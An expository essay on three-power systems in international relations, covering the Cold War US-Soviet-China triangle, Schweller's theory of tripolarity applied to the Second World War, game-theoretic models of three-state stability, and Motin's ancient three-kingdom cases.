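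The visits to Beijing were partly meant to improve Washington's bargaining position with Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger wanted *linkage*, meaning that American cooperation on matters the Soviets cared about, such as trade and arms control, would depend on Soviet help with Vietnam and the Middle East. The Soviets wanted to deal with each issue separately. Tancredi explains that linkage would work only if Moscow seemed to need a deal more than Washington did, and the prospect of an American alignment with China helped create that impression.

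Kissinger's rule was that the United States should always have more options towards both the Soviet Union and China than either had towards the other. This is a weaker condition than a romantic triangle, because the Soviet Union and China need not be enemies as long as both are closer to the United States than to each other. Kissinger also warned that they might retaliate if they felt that Washington was keeping them apart.

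Experts disagree about how much the United States gained. In May 1983 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held a Pentagon-sponsored workshop for 35 senior officials and academic specialists. According to Levin and Pollack's summary, some participants credited the opening to China with Soviet cooperation on SALT I and on the status of Berlin. Others thought SALT I was a bad bargain for the United States and pointed out that Soviet influence in the third world had kept growing. Most agreed that the United States could do little to influence Soviet policy directly by exploiting its place in the triangle.

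China's gain is clearer, because the Soviet-American alliance it feared most never formed, although Moscow repeatedly proposed an anti-Chinese front to Washington when relations between the two were good. But the Chinese also concluded that the Americans were using them, which made them warier of cooperation.

Moscow got its arms agreement but failed to stop the rapprochement between the United States and China. Aaron Friedberg's *The collapsing triangle* (1983) suggests that anxiety about American policy in the Far East first encouraged the Soviets to seek better relations with the West, and that the same anxiety may later have contributed to the decline of détente and the invasion of Afghanistan.

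### China becomes the pivot

The United States and China established full diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979. Dittmer classified relations after 1978 as a stable marriage between them, with the Soviet Union as the outcast. After the United States lost its listening posts near the Caspian Sea in the Iranian revolution, Deng Xiaoping suggested that it could monitor Soviet missile tests from Chinese territory. Détente ended when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

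In Dittmer's theory, as Tancredi summarises it, this pattern offers the fewest benefits but lasts the longest. Ross (1986) disagrees in *International Bargaining and Domestic Politics*, calling the pattern highly unstable because a state that sets out to win a partner may end up depending on that partner. Ross finds that shifts in the triangle determined when Beijing pressed Washington over Taiwan and when it accepted the status quo and waited for a stronger bargaining position. In August 1982 Washington said it would gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan.

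That September China announced an independent foreign policy, and in October it resumed talks with Moscow. The Sino-American marriage had lasted about three years, less than half as long as the supposedly unbalanced triangle before it. One case cannot refute structural balance theory, but this one counts against using the theory to predict timing.

By May 1983 the RAND participants generally agreed that China had taken over what they called the "swing" position. The Soviet threat to it seemed to have eased, and hostility between Washington and Moscow made a deal at its expense unlikely. Levin and Pollack describe a fairly consistent pattern in China's behaviour since 1970:

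- When it feared a Soviet-American deal, it moved closer to the United States.
- When Soviet-American relations worsened sharply, it kept its distance from both.
- When they were hostile but steady, it tried to exploit the tension.
- When one superpower threatened it directly, it turned to the other.

All four responses make sense for a weak member of a triangle. The second is the least obvious, but a state that depends on two rivals for its importance still does not want to be drawn into a war between them.

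Mikhail Gorbachev made overtures to China in a speech at Vladivostok in July 1986 and completed the reconciliation on a visit to Beijing in May 1989. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Sino-Soviet Relations and U.S. Policy* describes how the Soviet Union withdrew divisions from Mongolia and made larger reductions elsewhere in East Asia, and how China cut its ground forces. Each side made most of its cuts without a formal agreement, apparently assuming that the other would respond in time. China also benefited from the 1987 Soviet-American treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which removed the Soviet SS-20s even though China was not a party to it.

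For a few weeks all three relationships were reasonably good. Then, in June 1989, the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing and the United States imposed sanctions. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991. Triangular incentives can account for why China and the Soviet Union wanted to reconcile, but those incentives had existed since 1972. The new factor was Soviet policy, which had changed largely because Gorbachev wanted a calmer world in which to reform the economy.

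### Testing the triangle with data

A historian can find a motive involving the third state behind almost any move of the period. *Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1990) uses statistics to look for such motives in relations among the three states from 1948 to 1989.

They used three sets of *events data*, which record who did what to whom and score each action on a scale from hostile to cooperative. One of the main collections of this kind covers 1948 to 1978 and weights each type of event so that a treaty and a border clash can go on the same scale. Adding up the scores for each period gives six series, one for each state's behaviour towards each of the other two.

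Goldstein and Freeman analysed the series by *vector autoregression*, a method that predicts each series from the past values of all of them. In simplified form, the equation for Soviet behaviour towards the United States is

Soviet → US now = *a* × (Soviet → US before) + *b* × (US → Soviet before) + *c* × (US → China before) + other terms.

The coefficient *a* measures inertia, or how much a state continues its previous behaviour. A positive *b* means the Soviets reciprocate, answering cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility. The coefficient *c* measures the triangular response, and would be positive if American friendliness to China made the Soviets more cooperative towards the United States, as Nixon and Kissinger hoped.

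According to the summary in *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010), all three states showed both inertia and reciprocity, and none became more cooperative in response to hostility. The only triangular response was in Soviet–Chinese relations. When cooperation increased between the United States and both other states, the Soviet Union and China became more hostile to each other, as if each were punishing the other for dealing with Washington.

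This looks much like jealousy between suitors, so it supports part of Dittmer's model. But it gives little support to the claim that mattered most to American policy, that the pivot can gain concessions from each suitor by courting the other. That effect should have appeared in the suitors' behaviour towards the United States.

Vector autoregression detects habitual responses, so it could have missed a single dramatic bargain in 1972. Events data also depend on public reports, which didn't mention Kissinger's trip to Beijing until it was over. Goldstein and Freeman partly made up for this by examining six cooperative initiatives individually, including Nixon's visit to China and Gorbachev's Vladivostok speech. They concluded that relations had improved over the decades through advances followed by smaller setbacks.

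The statistical patterns were stable from the mid-1950s to the late 1960s and again from the early 1970s to the early 1980s. They changed around the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. In a further analysis, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, Goldstein and Freeman (1991) described the behaviour of all three countries as a fairly stable mixture of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity, with uneven connections among the three relationships.

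Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward, by contrast, found no short-term reciprocity among the three states in 1990. In their analysis, each state's behaviour followed its own past behaviour, and relations returned to a long-run level after a crisis. Goldstein's later work on the United States and China supported a two-player model over one with more players.

*Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) applied the method to 12 pairs of parties in the Middle East. Reciprocity within pairs was widespread, but parties responded significantly to American actions in only a few cases, including Iraq and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. These studies suggest that governments mostly react to what a rival does to them and only occasionally to what it does with somebody else.

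Goldstein and Freeman also expected that the three powers would not return to serious hostility. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the rivalry between the United States and China have since proved that forecast wrong.

### Was it really a triangle?

The Soviet Union and the United States had enormous nuclear arsenals and influence on every continent. China had neither, and some participants at the RAND workshop thought the three countries were so unequal that the idea of a triangle was misleading. In their view, the system was still bipolar, and China was one of several countries whose position affected the main contest. Japan, for instance, was very important to Chinese policy, but the triangle leaves it out.

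Another group considered triangular thinking unavoidable, because any dealings between two of the three powers affected the third. The Soviet divisions on the Chinese border are good evidence for this. Moscow had to prepare for a war on two fronts, and several participants argued that this helped to protect Western Europe. China tied down a large part of the Soviet army without having the means of a superpower, so the system could be triangular in diplomacy even if it was bipolar in capability.

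A third view was that the triangle is a useful metaphor but a poor guide to policy. One participant called good relations with two countries that are each other's enemies an "elusive optimum" and asked how anyone could stay friends with a friend's enemy for long. Others replied that the United States had done so from 1971 to 1980, if that only means having better relations with China and the Soviet Union than they had with each other. Most thought the early 1970s could not be repeated, because China had then faced an acute Soviet threat while recovering from the Cultural Revolution, and the Soviets had been eager for détente and an arms agreement.

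Participants agreed more on practical matters. They thought Washington should base its policy towards each country mainly on its dealings with that country, and that too much manipulation would backfire. They also broadly agreed that better relations with Moscow would help relations with Beijing. The Reagan administration had quarrelled with both, and China could relax as long as the superpowers were so hostile to each other. A country that wants to be the pivot needs friendly relations with both of the others, so it cannot gain leverage over one by being as hostile as possible to the other.

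One participant argued that the credible prospect of American security cooperation with China would deter Moscow more effectively than the cooperation itself, because Moscow would have less to lose once the United States, as the pivot, had committed itself.

### Splitting Russia from China

Russia and China are now the partners, and the United States is the outcast. In February 2022, three weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, Moscow and Beijing declared a friendship without limits. Tancredi classifies the relationship as a stable marriage in which the two weaker powers balance against the strongest. Americans debate whether Washington can break up the partnership, this time by courting Russia, a plan often called a "reverse Nixon".

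The argument for trying to pull Russia away from China is that China is Russia's neighbour and is growing stronger, so Russia should come to fear it more than the distant United States. In February 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said in an interview that it would be bad for the United States if Russia became China's permanent junior partner, but he doubted that Washington could ever pull Russia away completely.

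The Asan Forum's *Giving a New Jolt to Strategic Triangle Analysis* (2017) gives four reasons why the opening of 1971–72 is a poor precedent:

- China was then extremely isolated, and Russia is not.
- Beijing treats Moscow far better today than Moscow treated Beijing then.
- There is no split between them for Washington to exploit.
- The United States worried less about China than it once had about the Soviet Union.

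The fourth reason is weaker now that Washington treats China as its main rival. The first is weaker too, because the war in Ukraine cut Russia off from much of the West, but that has made Russia more dependent on China. The second and third still hold. The Asan Forum adds that Moscow and Beijing both regard their split in the 1960s as a disaster and take care to reassure each other about any approach to Washington.

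Russia and China showed little sign of a new split in 2025. In July the *South China Morning Post* reported that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had told the European Union's foreign policy chief that Beijing did not want Russia to lose in Ukraine, because the United States might then turn its full attention to China. President Trump met Vladimir Putin in Alaska in August. Within weeks Putin visited Beijing, and Russia's Gazprom announced an agreement with China on a second large gas pipeline.

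Dittmer's model implies a further difficulty. In 1971 the Soviet Union and China were already hostile to each other, so Washington became the pivot by improving its relations with both. Today Russia and China are friendly. If Washington improved relations with Moscow but remained hostile to Beijing, Russia would become the pivot, because it would be friendly with two countries that were hostile to each other. The United States would rise from outcast to suitor, which is an improvement, but it would then be competing with China for Russian favour. To regain the position it held under Nixon, it would also need good relations with Beijing and a quarrel between Russia and China that neither of them seems to want.

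## Schweller's case that three-power systems are especially unstable

China was much weaker than the two superpowers in the Cold War triangle. Schweller studies a more even contest, a tripolar system in which any two of the three states could defeat the third. *Tripolarity and the Second World War*, a 1993 article, argues that the world was in this position shortly before that war. Schweller turned the argument into a book about the war's origins, *Deadly imbalances* (1998), with Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as the three central powers.

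### The danger of being the odd one out

The argument starts from the fact that any two of the three poles are stronger than the third. If two poles stop worrying about each other, Motin explains, they can use the forces they no longer need at home to crush the third. Any cooperation between two poles therefore threatens the third's survival.

The isolated pole also has no one to turn to for help, because the only other two great powers are already aligned against it. In a system of five great powers, a state threatened by two others can look for help from the remaining two.

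The pole left out of an alliance also cannot save itself by its own efforts, a premise that appears in *Realpolitik e teoria da tripolaridade* (Matos 2022). Suppose each pole has a strength of 4. With two poles, if one increases its strength to 5, the other has to add only 1 to keep up. With three, if two combine, the third must double its strength to 8 to match them, and the allies can keep arming too.

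A tripolar system is thus supposed to be as tense as a bipolar one, without the choice of allies that a larger system offers. Motin adds that three poles have three relationships that could end in war, while two poles have only one. This may explain why three poles would be less stable than two, but not why they would be less stable than five, which have ten such relationships. The claim that three is the least stable number therefore depends on the shortage of allies.

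"Unstable" can mean either that a system is prone to war or that its structure is unlikely to last. Motin looks only at war, while Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, is mainly concerned with whether the existing order survives. On this view, a system is stable if the states that defend the order are far stronger than those that want to overturn it. If the challengers are stronger, the order will change sooner or later. A tripolar system in which two poles destroy the third is unstable in both senses, but one in which a pole collapses peacefully is unstable only in the second.

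### How strong a pole must be

According to Matos, Schweller counts a state as a pole if it has more than half the military capability of the strongest state. This threshold guarantees the first premise, because if B and C each have more than half of A's capability, together they have more than A.

Schweller calls the great powers below the threshold *lesser great powers*. In the 1930s these were Britain, France, Japan and Italy. None could stop a pole alone, but Matos says they played an important stabilising role as allies.

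Lesser great powers also weaken the premise that an isolated pole has no potential allies. Suppose the poles have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and the two strongest combine against the weakest. A lesser great power can have a strength of up to 2.5. If three of that size joined the weakest pole, their combined strength would be 10.5, against 9 for the attackers. A tripolar system is only as dangerous as Schweller suggests if the lesser powers are few, weak or unwilling to help.

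The threshold also makes it hard to say which systems are tripolar. Motin counts three great powers today. Schweller (2026), in *A Meaningless but Stable Future*, instead sees an "unbalanced bipolarity" alongside other centres of power and emerging multipolarity in some regions. If that is right, the theory of tripolarity does not apply to today's great powers.

### Four distributions of power

Three powers can be ranked by strength in four ways: all equal, one above two equals, one below two equals, or all different. Motin notes that Schweller's 1993 article distinguishes four tripolar distributions and that its predictions also depend on what the states want.

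Schweller divides states into two broad kinds. *Status quo* states want to keep what they have and expect to lose more than they would gain from a war of expansion, while *revisionist* states expect to gain more than they would lose. The predictions below are inferences from Schweller's premises and threshold, not Schweller's own hypotheses.

Since any two poles outweigh the third, the number of revisionists matters more than the distribution:

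- With no revisionists, nobody attacks. Schweller thinks that great powers in this position will manage the system together, as they did in Europe after 1815.
- With one revisionist, the two defenders are stronger and can preserve the order if they act together.
- With two revisionists, the lone defender is outmatched, and the order will probably change.
- With three revisionists, any two may combine, and nobody can rely on anybody.

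The distribution of power matters most when all three poles are revisionist, because it affects who allies with whom. Under the table's assumption that the victors divide the loser's strength in proportion to their own, each pole prefers the weakest partner it can win with, as in Gamson's theory.

| Distribution | Example | Pair that forms | Victors' strengths afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 4, 4, 4 | Any two | 6 and 6 |
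| One above two equals | 4, 3, 3 | The two weaker | 5 and 5 |
| One below two equals | 4, 4, 3 | The weakest and either of the others | 6.3 and 4.7 |
| All different | 5, 4, 3 | The two weaker | 6.9 and 5.1 |

In every case both victors are still above the threshold, so the system becomes bipolar.

Matos reproduces a graph from Schweller's book in which stability is lowest with three poles and rises as their number increases. But the graph assumes that all three poles in the tripolar system are revisionist, so it does not show that three satisfied powers would be in danger.

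A system with one revisionist is less safe than the arithmetic implies, because each defender may leave the fighting to the other. Schweller calls this *distancing*. A state that keeps away from a more threatened neighbour hopes to be attacked last. By then the aggressor may have exhausted itself, quarrelled with its allies or lost support at home, and other states may have joined the resistance. But distancing is very risky for a pole. If three poles have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and the strongest conquers the second and absorbs its strength, the last will face an enemy three times as strong as itself.

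### The weakest pole's choice

In Schweller's example, A, B and C have nine, six and three points of strength, and B and C both do best by joining forces. The reason C should join B is clearer in the exact results, which Motin rounds to whole numbers.

| Victors | Loser | Strengths afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | A 10.8, B 7.2 |
| A and C | B | A 13.5, C 4.5 |
| B and C | A | B 12, C 6 |

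Allies who divide the spoils in proportion to their strength keep the same ratio of power between them. When C chooses an ally, it is therefore choosing which state it will face once the third is defeated. If it joins A, that state will be three times as strong as C, and if it joins B, twice as strong. C would be at a disadvantage either way, and Motin observes that it has the greatest interest in preserving all three powers.

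But B and C together have nine points, the same as A, so they can't count on winning. If their chances are even, C will end up with six points half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of three, which it already has. A and C would fight B with twelve points against six. If they win more than two thirds of the time, C gains more on average by joining A. If they win 90% of the time, for example, C averages just over four points.

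C might still prefer B because it fears being alone with A. But A can offer C a larger share of the gains. If A gave C half of B's six points instead of a quarter, C would end up with six, the same as after a victory alongside B, and would be much more likely to win than with B.

By Schweller's own rule for what counts as a pole, the example has two poles and a lesser power, because C has only a third of A's strength. Suppose C has five points instead. B and C now outweigh A by eleven to nine, and if the stronger side always wins, C ends up with 9.1 points by joining B and 7.1 by joining A. Joining B also gives C an ally only slightly stronger than itself. Schweller's advice suits a third power that is close behind the other two, but may be bad for one that is far behind.

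### Hitler's moves from 1935 to 1941

In the guest blog review *Reconsiderations*, Peter T. (2016) explains that Schweller measured states' 1930s power with scores from the Correlates of War project, which combine industrial production, population and military strength. Matos reports that, by these measures, Germany became a pole in 1935 and grew quickly until 1938, though Motin dates the start of Schweller's tripolar period to 1936. The Soviet Union and the United States traded places as the strongest pole, with the Soviet Union ahead in 1935 and 1938. Germany had the fewest resources of the three.

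The states also had different aims. In the 1994 article, Schweller compares what a state would sacrifice to keep what it has with what it would sacrifice to gain more, and uses this to distinguish four types of state, which he names after animals.

| Type | To keep what it has | To gain more | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Pays a high price | Pays a low price | Resists aggressors, or hopes that others will |
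| Lamb | Pays a low price | Pays a low price | Appeases, keeps its distance or joins the stronger side |
| Jackal | Pays a high price | Pays an even higher price | Follows a stronger state for a share of the gains |
| Wolf | Cares much less about this | Risks everything | Attacks |

In Schweller's terms, Hitler's Germany was a wolf. In Matos's account of the theory, the Soviet Union was a revisionist with limited aims, or jackal, and the United States defended the status quo. The two weaker poles were therefore both revisionist, and under the theory they should have combined.

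Hitler wanted few allies, because fewer allies meant more spoils for each. His first choice was Britain, whose navy would have complemented the German army, but Britain wanted to preserve the balance of power in Europe. Hitler then attracted other revisionist states, beginning with Mussolini's Italy. Hungary received part of Czechoslovakia after the Munich agreement of September 1938, joined Germany's Anti-Comintern Pact in February 1939, and got more Czechoslovak territory in March.

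In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact. Germany received raw materials such as iron and oil, and no longer had to fear a war in the east while it fought in the west. The Soviet Union received military equipment, a share of eastern Europe and almost two years to prepare. By 1941 it had formed 125 new divisions. Schweller points out that a jackal may want these gains partly because they can help it resist the larger predator later.

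The pact also illustrates Schweller's account of *bandwagoning*, or siding with the stronger power. He argues that states usually do this for profit, whereas many scholars had treated it as giving in to a threat. He adds that a strong aggressor may reward states just for staying out of the opposing coalition. Hitler offered territory as this kind of reward to keep a rival alliance from forming. Japan also abandoned neutrality and joined the winning side after Germany's victories in May 1940.

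Hitler meanwhile tried not to provoke the United States. He restrained criticism of President Roosevelt in the German press and ordered submarines to avoid clashes with the Americans. By 1941 Germany dominated Europe and was at peace with both other poles. It then invaded the Soviet Union in June and declared war on the United States in December, creating the only coalition strong enough to defeat it.

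The pact between Germany and the Soviet Union fits the prediction that two revisionist poles will combine, but they did not combine against the third pole, the United States. They divided Poland, and Germany went on to fight Britain and France, which Schweller classes as lesser great powers. The United States stayed out of the war for more than two years.

The war's outcome fits the theory better, since Germany lost after facing both of the other poles. But the other two had not ganged up on Germany, which attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. The theory can explain why this was a disastrous mistake, but not why Hitler made it. Matos argues that Hitler had followed a practical policy until then and gave it up for ideological reasons, above all a wish to destroy Soviet communism.

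### Were there three poles?

Motin uses Schweller's own figures to argue that it is far-fetched to call the 1930s tripolar. In those figures, the leading military powers in 1940 are France, Germany and the Soviet Union, and Motin considers that distribution closer to a multipolar system. Germany had no clear military advantage over France even on the eve of the war.

Schweller does not seem to have replied to this objection. He could argue that France had a smaller population and less industry than Germany, and that the scores count both. His 1994 article also lists France among the "lambs", whose governments were unwilling or unable to make great sacrifices. But that label depends on will and political cohesion as well as strength, so it does not show whether France had enough capability to count as a pole.

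The defence also creates a problem for the rest of the list. The United States was certainly a pole if industry and population count, but if only existing military forces count, its small army gives it a weak claim and France has a strong one. Schweller needs a single measure that includes the United States and excludes France.

Peter T. makes a similar complaint about Britain's score, which is well below Germany's. Britain had a much stronger navy, a major financial centre, and the resources of India and the dominions. Germany was more powerful in the short run and Britain in the long run, and Peter T. doubts that such different kinds of strength can be reduced to numbers and compared.

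Governments at the time also misjudged one another's power. Even if the scores were accurate, Hitler was not acting on them. He expected German skill and Soviet political weakness to outweigh the Soviet Union's larger numbers, and he thought a shortage of shipping would keep the United States from intervening effectively in Europe.

Whether France was a pole matters because a fourth pole would have given an isolated one another possible ally. If France was a pole, its fall was the defeat of one pole by another while two more stood aside. Distancing could still explain that defeat, but the special dangers of a three-power system could not.

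### The number of powers or their aims

By 1994 Schweller had written that a system's stability depends more on the balance between revisionist and status quo states than on the distribution of capabilities. If so, a system of three status quo powers should be peaceful. An anonymous comment under Peter T.'s review argues that Schweller set out to explain war by the distribution of power and ended up explaining it by what states want.

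This may have been a deliberate choice, since the book combines the structure of the system with the attributes of states. Rose, in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, reviewed it as part of a school that makes the same combination. But Peter T. thinks that with several ranks of power, several kinds of aims and half a dozen strategies, the theory allows so many outcomes that it begins to describe events instead of explaining them.

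A simple calculation suggests that the poles' aims matter far more than their number. Suppose all poles are equally powerful and each independently has a one in three chance of being revisionist. Revisionists will then outnumber defenders about 26% of the time in a system of three poles and 21% of the time in a system of five. If each pole instead has a two in three chance of being revisionist, the figures are 74% and 79%, which makes three poles slightly safer than five.

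The number of poles still affects how quickly the balance can change. A lone revisionist among three equal poles needs only one ally to have the stronger side, while one among five needs two. In a three-power system, a change of government or policy in one capital can therefore leave the remaining status quo power outnumbered two to one.

Schweller's theory does not explain when such a change will happen. Matos calls this a gap, because the theory does not explain what makes a state revisionist. Matos tries to fill the gap with *Realpolitik*, a leader's willingness to calculate coolly in the interest of the state's survival. But this describes how carefully a leader pursues a goal more than where the goal comes from. Stalin and Roosevelt both practised Realpolitik in Matos's account, but Stalin wanted to revise the existing order and Roosevelt defended it.

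## Models and cases for and against three-power stability

Schweller mainly fears that two of three powers will combine to destroy the third. Wagner argues that the two will stop before destroying it, because each would fear how the other might use its gains.

### Why the third state comes to the rescue

*The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner, 1986) models international politics as a game in which every state can see the others' moves and nobody enforces agreements. As an illustration, suppose A, B and C have strengths of 120, 100 and 80, and the stronger side always wins. If A conquered B and took over its strength, A would have 220 to C's 80, so C has to help B. Together, B and C have 180 to A's 120, enough to deter A.

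If A and B both attack C, nobody is left to rescue it. But C can turn all its forces against one attacker, say B, which lets A seize C's resources unopposed. Once A holds more than 150, half of the total, it will be stronger than B and what remains of C combined. B has to stop fighting C and turn on A before that happens, so C survives. How much of C survives depends on how fast an unopposed attacker can absorb resources and how long the others need to redirect their forces. Wagner suggests that the quarrel between Washington and Moscow over the division of Germany may be a real example of allies falling out this way.

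Wagner finds that systems of two to five states can all be stable, and that in one well-defined sense three is the most stable number. Conflicts of interest promote stability, while a greater ability to make binding agreements may reduce it. In the example, C survives only because A and B cannot trust each other.

Wagner also treats stability and peace as separate results. Only some distributions of power lead to both, and the most stable of these are unequal.

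### Buying safety

In their 1989 book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose likewise distinguish two kinds of stability. A system is stable if no state is in danger of losing its sovereignty, and *resource stable* if the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies grow faster than others. In their theory, a system like the one above is stable but not resource stable, because a threatened state can save itself by giving away some of its resources.

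Suppose A and B threaten to destroy C. They would have to divide the total of 300 equally, because if either got more than 150 it could conquer the other. A can therefore expect at most 150, a gain of 30. C can offer A those 30 units at once. A gains as much as it would from the war without fighting, so it accepts, and the coalition with B breaks up.

A, B and C now have strengths of 150, 100 and 50. A cannot defeat B and C together. B will not help A take anything more from C, because one more unit would make A stronger than B and C combined. B cannot safely attack C either, since A would use the opportunity to gain more than half of the total strength.

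| Threatening pair | Victim | Cheapest payment | A, B and C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | 30 to A | 150, 100, 50 |
| A and C | B | 30 to A | 150, 70, 80 |
| B and C | A | 50 to B | 70, 150, 80 |

The victim always transfers resources to the stronger of the two attackers, because that attacker needs less to reach 150. C, the weakest, therefore survives but never gains anything, even when it is on the winning side. In Caplow's triads, by contrast, the weakest member was the most popular ally.

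Wagner points out that C's transfer of 30 units works only if B, the weaker attacker left out of the deal, has no chance to respond. If C handed over the units slowly, B could make a counter-offer, and B and C would then both prefer to join forces against A.

### When the rescue or the payment fails

Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, prove a similar result without assuming that anyone can enforce agreements. They claim only to have found at least one world in which a balance of power protects every state, and they compare it to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. In that world, states compete for a single, infinitely divisible resource, which they also use to win wars.

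Real assets often come in large units, such as a province or a fleet. If the smallest thing C can give away is worth 40, giving it to A would raise A to 160, and A could then conquer both of the others. Giving it to B would raise B only to 140, so B could still gain by joining A to eliminate C.

Stability also depends on speed and geography. If A can conquer B in a week and C needs a month to mobilise, C will arrive too late. C may also be badly placed to intervene. Niou and Ordeshook (1987), in *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems*, find that when geography affects attack and defence, only particular countries can act as the balancer, as Britain did in the 18th and 19th centuries. A country in the middle, such as Germany from 1871 to 1945, faces different pressures from those on the edges.

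Wagner's argument that C will rescue B depends on conquest making the victor stronger. Suppose A has 120 units of strength, B has 100 and C has 80, and A loses one unit for every unit of B's that it defeats. A will end the war with 20 of its own units plus whatever it captures from B. If it captures fewer than 60, it will be weaker than C, so C does better to stay out. Polborn and Polborn find that two players may fight while the third watches.

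The hardest assumption to judge is how far two states can trust each other. In Schweller's example, B and C defeat A and end up with twelve and six points. If the stronger side always wins, B can now destroy C, so C should never have agreed to those terms. The coalition makes sense for C only if it can rely on B's promises or on other protection afterwards, such as a mountain range. Schweller's pessimism therefore depends on two states being able to cooperate long enough to destroy the third, which Wagner's optimism assumes they can't do.

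Fearon, a political scientist, finds that a weaker state may keep making concessions until it has almost nothing left if small changes in resources greatly change the odds of winning a war. If the odds are less sensitive to resources, concessions lead to a stable division.

The contest formula from the discussion of alliances roughly illustrates the difference. With an exponent of 5, a state with 60% of the resources wins 88% of the time, so it can demand much more than it has, and each concession strengthens its next demand. With an exponent of 0.5, a state with 70% of the resources wins only 60% of the time, so its weaker rival can demand more than it has. Ordeshook and colleagues' model is closer to the first case, because any advantage in strength is decisive. In their model, the payments stop at 150 only because B will step in.

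### Models in which a third power makes war more likely

Some arguments on the other side don't depend on two powers conspiring. One, which Motin takes from a 1972 article by Ronald Yalem, is the count of relationships that could end in war. This count treats all three relationships as equally dangerous, but Wayman suggests in *Bipolarity and War* that the likelihood of war depends on how many pairs are hostile beyond some critical level. If B and C are allies against A, only two of the three pairs are hostile.

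Such an alliance may make war more likely, though. Wayman studied wars among the major powers from 1816 to 1965 and distinguished two kinds of bipolarity. In the 20th century, wars were smaller when two states held most of the power, but more frequent when alliances divided the states into two camps. Wayman explains the higher frequency partly by the loss of neutral states that could mediate. When two of three powers ally against the third, no neutral power remains. The 19th-century data did not support this part of the argument, however.

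Motin also cites the physicist Alvin Saperstein, who found in a 1991 mathematical model that three-power systems were more violent than two-power ones. A simple arms race, which is not Saperstein's model, shows one possible reason. Suppose each state buys 10 units of arms every year plus 0.6 units for every unit its rivals had the year before. Two such states level off at 25 units each. With three states, each responds to two rivals, so when all three add one unit, each adds 1.2 more the next year, and the buildup never levels off.

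The result changes if a state facing two rivals responds less to each. If the response to each rival falls from 0.6 to 0.3, three states also settle at 25 units. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in 1964 that a larger number of powers calms arms races because each has to divide its attention among its rivals. Wayman notes that the political scientist Kenneth Waltz drew the opposite lesson, because he thought divided attention would lead to miscalculation.

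Gallop (2016) finds that a third state can make war unavoidable even if all three know one another's strength and can commit to a settlement. Bargaining between two states is easier. In a simplified example, two equally strong states dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. Each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both would accept any peaceful division that gives each at least 40.

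Now suppose three states dispute the same prize, and any two can certainly defeat the third but would lose 20 in total in the fighting, leaving them 80 to share. In any peaceful division, the two states with the smallest shares have at most 67 between them, so they will prefer to fight if they can trust each other to share the winnings. Peace becomes possible only if the winning pair would lose more than a third of the prize in a war.

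### Nine central wars

Motin turns to history, looking for systems that clearly had three great powers for more than a few years. Three ancient systems qualify. Motin uses them to test three hypotheses:

- Three-power systems are more violent than others.
- The two weaker powers ally against the strongest.
- When one power is about to collapse, the other two try to seize as much of it as they can.

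The measure of violence is the *central war*, an intense conflict that involves most of the great powers and could threaten the survival of at least one.

| System | Powers, strongest first | Central wars | Average interval | Started by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean, 281–202 BC | Egypt, Seleucid Empire, Macedon | 4 | 20 years | Seleucids 3, Egypt 1 |
| China's Three Kingdoms, 214–264 | Wei, Wu, Shu (Shu was ahead of Wu until 219) | 3 | 17 years | Shu 1, Wu 1, Wei 1 |
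| China, 535–577 | At first Eastern Wei, Liang, Western Wei; later Northern Qi, Northern Zhou, Chen | 2 | 22 years | Liang 1, Northern Zhou 1 |

Together these systems had nine central wars in 174 years, or one every 19 years. Motin gives one every 39 years for systems with more than three great powers, based on Europe from 1556 to 1945, and one every 35 years for systems with two. A larger dataset puts these figures at 85 and 31 years, respectively.

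The evidence for the second hypothesis is mixed. Macedon and the Seleucids, two of the kingdoms that succeeded Alexander the Great's empire, were on good terms for most of the period and attacked Egypt together in 260 BC, but Macedon often left the fighting to the Seleucids. Wu and Shu became firm allies against Wei in the 220s, but only after Wu had pledged allegiance to Wei in 217 and taken territory from Shu. In the sixth century the two weaker states never formed an open alliance, although they fought the strongest state more than they fought each other.

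Motin finds four cases of two powers preying on a collapsing third. In 203 BC, with Egypt in revolt and its king dead, Macedon and the Seleucids secretly agreed to divide Egypt's territory. When Wei invaded Shu in 263, Wu first tried to help its ally with diversionary attacks. When the attacks failed, Wu rushed troops into eastern Shu to take what it could before Wei did.

In Wagner's model, if A, B and C have strengths of 120, 100 and 80, B should defend C for as long as C can be saved. After that, B has to seize at least 50 of C's 80 units to keep A from getting more than half the total.

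Motin unexpectedly found that the second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars, the strongest started two, and the weakest started none. Motin suggests that the second power hopes to replace the first and doesn't expect the third to side with the leader. The third wants both of the others to survive, because otherwise it would be left alone with the winner.

### How much the ancient cases can prove

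Nine wars is a small sample. If central wars happened at random once every 39 years on average, a period of 174 years would contain nine or more about 4% of the time, or about 7% of the time at the two-power rate of one every 35 years. The count also depends on where one war ends and the next begins. Motin remarks that the fighting among the Three Kingdoms was almost continuous and could count as a single conflict, which would reduce the total to seven. At the rate of one every 39 years, seven or more wars would occur about 16% of the time. On the other hand, Motin leaves out the joint attack on Egypt in 202 BC, which marks the end of the first system.

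Motin chose cases that differed in as many respects as possible, so that any common pattern would likely come from the number of powers. But in every case the states were also fragments of a fallen empire that their rulers wanted to reunite. Schweller would call all of these states revisionist. Their wars show how three ambitious powers behave, but three satisfied ones might behave quite differently.

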